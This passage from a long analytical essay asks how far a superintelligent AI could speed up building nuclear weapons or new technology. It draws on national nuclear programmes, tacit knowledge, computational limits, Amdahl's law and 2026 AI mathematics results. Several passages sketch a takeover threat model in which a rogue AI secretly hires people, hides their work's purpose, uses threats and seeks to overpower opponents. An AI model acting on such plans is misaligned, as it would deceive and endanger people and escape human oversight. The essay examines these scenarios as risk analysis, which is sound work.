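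Dobson and Selden had produced only a document. Their imaginary country already had laboratories, workshops and somewhere to make the parts. C. R. Henry, who wrote an appendix on costs, said the major expense was producing plutonium. He estimated that the plants for it would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. In today's money that is very roughly $600 million and $100 million. The exercise did not require them to find the site, hire those people, obtain the uranium or keep the project secret. Frank added that even stolen blueprints would pass on less than people imagined, because so much of the skill is tacit knowledge.

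Yudkowsky and Soares's 200,000 instances of GPT-5 would do three person-years of thinking in under two minutes, even at human speed. The actual design work would take longer, and the instances would have to be as capable as Dobson and Selden. But even eliminating the design time would not bring Henry's plants any closer to completion.

Henry's estimate suggests that money may be one of the smaller obstacles. A successful online business could earn $600 million, and so might an AI that was good at running one. But the estimate is for an industrial site with hundreds of workers in a country whose government has approved it, and an AI with the money would still need such a country.

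### States that tried later

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, compares the national programmes that followed. He counts seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more countries started after 1970. Three of those got a bomb, in about 17 years on average, six gave up, and Iran's programme was still undecided. Countries were taking longer and failing more often, even though the technology was older and better known.

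South Africa was one of the three successes, with Pakistan and North Korea. Its government approved the work in 1974. By the time it stopped the programme at the end of the 1980s, it had six finished bombs, which it then took apart. The state arms company that assembled them had a few hundred people working on them by the end, not counting those who ran the plant that supplied the uranium. The Manhattan Project had 130,000. The difference shows how far the requirements had fallen in forty years, at least for a country with its own uranium mines, trained engineers and a functioning industry.

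Iraq employed several thousand people in its nuclear weapons programme without producing a bomb. According to Hymans, it spent ten years and $1 billion and hid most of the programme, but still had no weapons-grade uranium when the Gulf War began in 1991. Inspectors were later shocked by how many large, well-equipped secret facilities they found.

Libya achieved even less. It bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, but according to an American government report it could not "put them together and make them work". When inspectors arrived after Muammar al-Qaddafi gave up the project in 2003, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates.

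Hymans blames management. A nuclear programme needs large numbers of educated people who cooperate, think for themselves and tell their superiors the truth, and they won't do this for a boss who rules by fear and bribes. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the Iraqi programme. He made his scientists compete against each other, repeat work that others had already done, and change direction in ways that wasted years of effort. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the teams, how long it would take to get an important machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test run.

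China built its bomb during a famine, while Iraq and Libya had oil money and failed, so poverty does not explain the failures. A review of Hymans's book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes China as his main contrast to the failed programmes. Mao Zedong gave the project high priority, and Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, had enough freedom to run it well, so China tested a bomb after about five years.

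Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, reads the same history differently. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that the technical barrier has already come down. He looked at 21 national programmes to build gas centrifuges, the machines that most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. The technology dates from the 1960s and has hardly needed to change, while ordinary engineering has improved everywhere. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, quotes his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same. He also thinks that export controls can't hold for ever, and that countries go without the bomb mostly because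 they don't want it enough.

Hymans and Kemp both think that knowledge and equipment are no longer what stops a state from building nuclear weapons, but they disagree about how many states are too badly run to use them. Hymans expects programmes to fail, while Kemp generally expects them to succeed. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, however, Kemp says that states still have to know how to run a research programme, and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, the same countries Hymans uses as examples.

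Some of the slowdown Hymans describes may come from a change in which countries were trying. Kemp points out that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Once most well-run countries had decided against the bomb, a larger share of those still pursuing it were bound to be dictatorships, and their record doesn't show how Sweden would have done. The 17-year average also rests on only three countries. Hymans gives some credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but notes that its controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began.

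The evidence from Iran is inconclusive. Hymans observed in 2012 that American and Israeli officials had predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, then by 2005, 2010 and 2015, and he suggested it might never come. Iran still had no bomb in 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. By then, however, it had enriched a large amount of uranium close to weapons grade, so incompetence does not easily explain why it had no bomb. Its leaders seem to have held back from the last step, as Kemp would expect.

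### What an AI would change

AI is getting better at scientific reasoning, but the Nth Country Experiment suggests that this was already the easiest part of making a nuclear weapon. Nuclear security specialists make a similar point. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, held workshops with a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the "principal bottleneck" for somebody who wants a weapon is access to nuclear material, not knowledge. The specialists were most worried about theft of material and sabotage of nuclear sites, which they thought AI could make easier by piecing together scattered public information, helping people plan and deceiving staff. They expected AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones.

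An industry body has an interest in reassuring conclusions, but this conclusion fits the Manhattan Project's accounts and the histories of Iraq and Libya. The specialists also admitted that they could check little, because much of the information needed for a realistic test is classified. They therefore examined the security of civilian sites and materials instead of weapons development.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more worried, because they think AI could help a state hide. Assembling a bomb can take place in a small laboratory that nobody notices, so governments and inspectors watch the production of fissile material instead, which usually needs large and visible plants. If AI replaces scarce experts and new manufacturing methods shrink the plants, a secret programme becomes harder to spot. To set out the race between hiding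 and detecting, Allison and Herzog use a simple index:

relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

Allison and Herzog start with 20 for hiding and 50 for detecting, which they chose to reflect what most specialists believe about the present balance. The index therefore begins at −30, with the detectors ahead. They then suppose that the ability to hide grows quickly with AI before levelling off, while detection improves in jumps, usually after an embarrassing crisis. The hiders take the lead once they have gained 30 points more than the detectors. Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking about policy, not as a forecast, and it doesn't show whether AI will actually give hiders that advantage.

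They also discuss an objection from another specialist, Montgomery, that states often struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes. Earlier proliferators, such as Libya, bought complicated hardware but lacked the skills and institutions to use it. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because ordinary businesses already use it and a state will have people who know how. That is plausible for help with calculations and paperwork, but Libya's trouble was with machines, which someone would still have to assemble after an AI explained how they work.

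Governments and companies have begun to test AI models. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been working since that April with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which it used to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or politics.

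In a test on several hundred invented prompts, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent correctly, catching 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raising no false alarms. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use almost none are, so the test was a poor guide to how often the classifier would raise a false alarm. When Anthropic began using it on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East, which a later review step cleared. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was there.

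All this concerns how well a filter recognises a question. Anthropic's account doesn't estimate how much an unfiltered model could help a weapons programme, and the NNSA has good reasons not to release such a figure. More recent tests are no easier for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results.

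Researchers have been more open about biological and chemical weapons, and there too they are unsure how much practical obstacles still matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that it remains very uncertain how much this adds to the real-world danger (as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Nuclear weapons require much more industry, so better instructions should make less difference.

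The Frontier Model Forum looked only at people misusing AI, and Allison and Herzog write about states. An AI acting for itself would be in a different position. Hymans's work on management is relevant here because a programme staffed by AIs might avoid many of the problems that ruined Iraq's. The AIs could share results at once instead of repeating each other's work, and they would have less reason than Obeidi to lie to a superior about how long a job will take. If bad organisation is now the main thing that stops states from building nuclear weapons, an AI that organises well would be valuable to any government that listened to it.

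An AI without a government behind it would have to hire people, and it would probably have to hide the purpose of their work from them. It could motivate them with high pay or threats, but Hymans thinks greed and fear ruined the later programmes. Workers who didn't know the project's purpose also couldn't notice when part of it made no sense. The scientists of the 1940s were willing to work as they did because they believed in what they were doing. An AI might get the same commitment from people it had persuaded to share its aims, but it would then have to recruit a large movement in secret.

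Some weapons may also need tests before anyone can trust the design. Dobson and Selden thought their own design was credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, are far more powerful, and several countries had already exploded them by then. Dobson and Selden lacked understanding here, rather than money or material, and a much more intelligent designer might solve the problem by calculation.

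## How far thought can replace experiment

Whether a cleverer designer could have skipped the tests that Dobson and Selden thought necessary depends on how much a mind can infer from observations it already has. Yudkowsky thinks a mind could infer vastly more than humans do, and argued for this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, spelling out a binary message. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and delivers half a megabyte in total. The message is a single frame of something like a film, sent from a universe with different physics, and the next frame arrives ten years later. By the third frame, physicists have a theory of the other universe that later frames hardly change. Humanity concludes that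 it lives in a simulation run by rather dim aliens, and it outwits them in what the aliens experience as three days.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's simpler theory. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight and discards those that don't fit the data. This would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence could never come close to it, but he thinks there is a lot of room between that ideal and human reasoning.

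The story also contains some good arguments for experiments. After ten years of work, the best minds on Earth still have two rival theories of the first frame. The second frame eliminates one of them within 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive at one bit per second. When the humans get onto the aliens' internet, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn a great deal from experiments the aliens have already done.

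### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. This would look like evidence against the theory to an observer that didn't know about the Earth.

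Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a gravitational force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which in ten seconds would move each of them a little over a billionth of a metre. (The essay's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to get. It came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight passing the Sun during an eclipse.

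Many other theories fit the frames just as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. titotal illustrates the problem with one picture of an apple and another of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly deduce either from the pictures.

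Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, makes the difficulty exact. For two theories A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same frames, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand more frames of the same kind. Yudkowsky's point that one bit can eliminate half the possibilities holds only when the theories make different predictions about that bit. He acknowledges in *That Alien Message* that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. An experiment can create conditions in which the theories predict different results.

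Yudkowsky claimed that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of candidate theories, and titotal argues that it would have no reason to rank the theory near the top. Both could be right. Einstein started from the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, so the spaceship theory might lead a clever observer towards relativity. But a long list of candidates is of little use to someone who has to build something that works, and ranking the right theory first takes the right observations.

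An AI with an internet connection would avoid this problem, because it could look up every established law of physics, including general relativity and all the laws that matter for ordinary technology. But it would also need to know how a particular new material, molecule or machine will behave, which textbooks mostly don't cover.

### Calculating what matter will do

In principle the AI could work this out from the laws. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in matter, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. It describes the electrons by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with ten points along each side. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions. Two electrons have a million joint arrangements, and the computer has to keep track of them all because the electrons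 repel each other. For N electrons:

numbers to store = 1,000ᴺ

A water molecule has ten electrons, so even this coarse grid requires 10³⁰ numbers, far more than all the world's computers could hold. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total and require 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A bigger computer barely helps, because one with 10,000 times as much memory could handle only one more electron.

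Chemists and physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons at each point in space and ignores most of the detail about their joint arrangements. This makes the calculation feasible, but nobody knows the exact formula for how the electrons' repulsion depends on their density, so physicists estimate it. The simplest estimates are accurate for many properties but badly wrong for others. For silicon, they predict a band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) of about half the true value, an error too large for chip design.

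More accurate methods exist, but their computing time rises steeply with the number of electrons. The table compares growth rates for two methods, with both set to one minute for 100 electrons, although the accurate one would actually take much longer.

| Growth in cost | 100 electrons | 1,000 electrons | 10,000 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| N³ (common forms of density functional theory) | 1 minute | 17 hours | 2 years |
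| N⁷ (a standard high-accuracy method for molecules) | 1 minute | 19 years | 190 million years |

With 10,000 times the computing power, the first method could handle about 22 times as many electrons in the same time, and the second only about four times as many.

A superintelligence might still be able to predict what it needs to. Researchers have already found versions of the accurate methods that need less computation, because they exploit the fact that distant electrons hardly affect each other, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. Quantum computers may eventually avoid the storage problem, though present ones are too small and error-prone for most such work. Engineers also rarely need an exact answer. They can use a rough calculation to rule out most of a thousand candidate materials and then make the few that remain. That saves many experiments but not all of them, and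 the AI can't know in advance which of its approximations will fail on a material unlike any that people have measured.

Even a perfect calculation would describe only an ideal sample. A real piece of silicon contains impurities and cracks that affect its properties, so somebody has to examine it to predict how it will behave.

Chaos sets another limit. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation of the weather with a number rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506, and before long the simulated weather bore no resemblance to the first run. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly like this:

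error after time t = initial error × 2^(t/T)

Here T is the time an error takes to double. If T is two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by about 20 days. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, and better reasoning can't substitute for these measurements. The real atmosphere is harder to predict because errors in small eddies double much faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

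A designer can often avoid chaos. Engineers build bridges and engines to behave predictably, and a thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and correcting it, so it doesn't need a forecast. Chaos is therefore a much less serious obstacle for a machine in a sealed box than for a plan that relies on the weather.

### AlphaFold and its data

Protein structure is the best example of something people once thought hopeless to predict. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shape from the chain. In his 2022 list, he says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the program with which Google DeepMind largely solved the problem for single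 proteins in 2020.

Critics had assumed that predicting how a protein folds meant simulating the physics. AlphaFold used less computation by learning patterns that connect amino-acid chains to their folded shapes, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. The huge amount of computation needed for an exact calculation is therefore weak evidence that nobody can find a good shortcut.

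However, AlphaFold learned those patterns from experiments, and it replaced many later ones because researchers had already done so many. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and the archive held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The program also compared each chain with related chains from other species, which people had collected by sequencing living things.

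*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, objected that AlphaFold gave only one static shape per protein and couldn't handle several proteins joined together or proteins bound to other molecules. Those limits have partly gone, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many such combinations, though it also had more measured structures to learn from. The reply also argued more broadly that predicting the shape of a natural protein is far from designing a working machine out of proteins without testing it, and that objection is still reasonable.

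When the United States stopped test explosions of its nuclear weapons in 1992, its weapons laboratories turned to supercomputers and smaller experiments to check that the ageing stockpile would still work. Their simulations are trusted largely because the laboratories can compare them with records of more than a thousand earlier explosions. A weapon nobody has invented would have no test records, and the closest data would come from measurements made for other reasons. How closely those data matched the new weapon would vary a lot from one invention to another.

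### Thinking 10,000 times faster

MIRI accepts that new technology usually takes testing. In *The Problem*, it asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. But MIRI adds that a car that goes 100 times faster doesn't let anyone shop for groceries 100 times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop.

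MIRI argues that scientists who think much faster than we do would change how they work. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because tests are cheap. Designers of space probes can't do that, so they plan carefully, run simulations and rely on a few expensive tests. Every test is slow to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do, and it has time to approach every project the way those designers approach a space probe. MIRI also expects such a mind to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because small things allow faster experiments.

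Smaller experiments can run faster. The time a molecule takes to diffuse through water is proportional to the square of the distance, so shrinking an experiment to a tenth of its size makes diffusion 100 times faster. Biology can also be fast at small scales, and some bacteria divide every twenty minutes. But sometimes an experiment needs to test the effects of size, and a small model of an industrial plant won't reveal every fault of the full-sized one.

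Space probes support MIRI's case less well. Engineers spend years shaking, freezing and baking the parts on the ground before launch, and they still get surprises. NASA's InSight lander carried a probe to Mars that was supposed to hammer itself several metres into the soil. The team had tested it on Earth in imitation Martian soil, but the real soil clumped and gave it too little grip. In January 2021, after nearly two years of rescue attempts, the team gave up with the probe barely below the surface. More thought beforehand might have led to a sturdier design, but the team could not have worked out by thought alone what the soil at that spot was like.

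How much speed the scientists would gain overall is a simple calculation, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Let e be the share of a project's time that goes on irreducible tests, the ones that no amount of planning can remove or shorten. The rest, 1 − e, is thinking. If the AI thinks k times faster, the thinking shrinks to (1 − e)/k of the original time while the tests take as long as before, so:

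speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

With k = 10,000 and e = 0.2, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.00008, so the speed-up is about 5. With e = 0.02, the speed-up is about 50. The table also includes k = 50, the thinking speed that AI 2027 assumed for the end of 2027.

| Share of time on irreducible tests (e) | Speed-up with k = 50 | Speed-up with k = 10,000 | Ten-year project with k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
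| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2 years |
| 0.02 | 25 | 50 | 10 weeks |
| 0.001 | 48 | 909 | 4 days |
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 9 hours |

When e is 0.2, making the AI think 200 times faster gains almost nothing. However fast it thinks, the speed-up can't exceed 1/e. So people who agree about how fast a superintelligence would think can still disagree about whether it needs two years or four days, because they disagree about e.

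*Contra EY* argues for a high e from history. It contrasts quick projects, such as the jet fighter that Lockheed built in 143 days, with technologies that had little to build on. The Wright brothers took four years to get a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The first messenger RNA vaccines reached mass production 36 years after scientists first synthesised the molecule, which carries instructions for making proteins. The essay concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

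These intervals are a poor measure of e, though. The essay counts 40 years from Einstein's theory to the atomic bomb, but for most of that time nobody was trying to build one, and the work took six and a half years once physicists knew about fission. In much of the rest of the history, people were thinking slowly, lacked money, or were waiting for somebody else to invent a part. An AI might avoid much of that delay.

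Moderna's Covid vaccine is a cleaner test because the start and end are clear. The company had a first batch 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after large trials. Eliminating those 45 days with AI would have shortened the whole process by about 13 per cent. Somebody who didn't care about harming patients could have skipped most of the trials, so e also depends on how sure the builder needs to be. An AI that gets only one attempt at overpowering its opponents would have good reason to be very sure.

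An AI can lower e by running tests in parallel, but only if the tests don't depend on each other's results and it can pay for the extra equipment and people. A state laboratory can try a hundred samples at once, while an AI with a rented server has to order each test from a company, wait for shipping, and risk someone there becoming suspicious of the samples. A low e is most plausible for an AI that already has laboratories, but under the original hypothesis, the AI starts with none.

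### Mathematics, where nothing has to be built

In mathematics, e is close to zero because mathematicians don't need a laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. If fast thinking can replace experiments in any field, the results should appear in mathematics first, and they did in 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9 per cent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the published problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the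 average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot.

Checks of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have gone fairly well so far but are far from finished. The company withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is most worried about the majority of manuscripts, which nobody has checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

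Some proofs are usable before anyone understands them. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that one of OpenAI's October results had simplified his research, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof. The proof had not yet passed review.

Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is nevertheless a genuine solution. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours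 to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Checking therefore took about 16 per cent of the total time, but faster computers would shorten it as well, whereas they would not speed up a chemical reaction in a laboratory.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library checked that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards the right approach, so the AI did not work alone. Nobody has yet written a human-readable explanation of the proof.

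Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him but also raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The proof doesn't settle which view is right, but it does make it hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know.

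In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among those examining the proof, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya*. If the proof holds up, anyone who argues that a problem is hopeless because no fast method is known should be more careful. But the disproof would not make electrons easy to simulate. Computer scientists think the general problem of many interacting electrons is harder than the puzzle, and a computation whose time grows more slowly than exponentially can still take too long to be practical.

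Other results point to firm limits. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that some quantities are simple to define but impossible to calculate efficiently by ordinary arithmetic, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports. The next day OpenAI claimed to have found a way to multiply large N-by-N grids of numbers with work that grows as N^2.25, and to have proved that no method can improve on that rate. Density functional theory relies heavily on such operations, so in theory a tenfold larger system might need 178 times as much computation instead of 1,000 times. Whether the method is any faster on real computers is still unknown.

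In a contrasting case from physics, OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists whom OpenAI asked to examine the proof accepted it on 10 November but said they did not fully understand it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof an important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments so well.

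Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, is much harsher. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he rejects OpenAI's claim to have solved half of the official problem and calls the announcement a publicity stunt. He also points out that OpenAI's "completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leaves out the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Even a flawless proof about a set of equations would not show whether nature obeys them. Physicists found the Higgs particle by experiment in 2012, using a collider 27 kilometres around.

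Biology still requires laboratory work, which limits how much time an AI's insight can save. A group of biologists might spend four years studying unfamiliar enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) in the laboratory, then share its findings with an AI that instantly notices something the group missed. If the biologists would have needed another year to notice it themselves, the project takes four years instead of five, a speed-up of 1.25. A more intelligent AI given the same findings could not have saved more time, because the laboratory work had already taken four years.

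## Practical skill that is not written down

Laboratory work takes skill as well as time, and an AI that has learned mostly from text may lack that skill. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The "perhaps" matters because an AI can ask people for knowledge they haven't written down, but if they can't put it into words, the AI has to practise or hire someone who already has the skill.

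The sociologist Harry Collins studied this by tracing how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It cost no more than about £2,000 to build, and someone who had made the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked with one. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy, but couldn't get it to work and gave up.

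The people with working lasers couldn't have written complete instructions, because they didn't fully understand the device. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory's success turned out to depend on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. Visitors came away believing that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British team filed theirs roughly to shape, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

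Some of the missing knowledge would have been easy to write down. The British universities were competing, so their scientists answered visitors' questions but didn't volunteer anything else. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one American team began by phoning the people who wrote it. Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British and a French laboratory had built the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians.

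*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and other researchers took about twenty years to repeat the result. Collins thought slightly fuller reports would have helped.

An AI could also telephone a laboratory. But Collins later added that nobody had managed to build the laser using information from a middleman who had not built one himself. An AI that has read everything about a technique but never used it is in much the same position as that middleman.

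According to Taber's review of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later made the stronger claim that machines can't act on an important kind of tacit knowledge, which belongs to society as a whole, because they can't interpret social situations. Chatbots now handle social conventions well enough to make this doubtful, but the laser builders weren't missing knowledge of social conventions.

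### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if design work stopped and the experienced designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent parts of it instead of copying it.

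Early copies of the atomic bomb took surprisingly long to build. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans tested the following month. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though some British scientists had worked on that project. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, adds that American designers insisted their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgment.

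The Soviet delay is weak evidence about skill, because a country wrecked by war also had to build an industry to make plutonium. The early failures of the Livermore laboratory are better evidence. When the laboratory opened in 1952, the United States already had that industry, and the designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so feeble that it left the test tower standing. But they had chosen unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was only part of the cause.

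The Livermore story comes from Dennis's article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Dennis notes that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty such designers even at the height of the Cold War. But he concludes that missing skill is a "show slower" and not a "show stopper", because a programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed. The Soviet Union and Britain both built bombs by reinventing the skill themselves, and every later country has had the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept part of this, saying that nothing in their research rules out somebody building a crude weapon fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

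Manufacturers can also build skill into equipment. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one without help from a former student of its inventor. Companies now sell accelerators. One common method of copying DNA at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Such equipment makes many techniques easier for an AI with money, but companies make it only for techniques that enough customers want.

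### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in the submarine-carried W76 warhead, and had to recover it. American workers last made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the NNSA, the agency in charge of the stockpile, began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, nearly everyone who understood it had retired or left, and little remained of the old production facilities except a small pilot plant.

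GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes the attempt to restart Fogbank production. The NNSA considered a substitute but dropped the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $22 million to address the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

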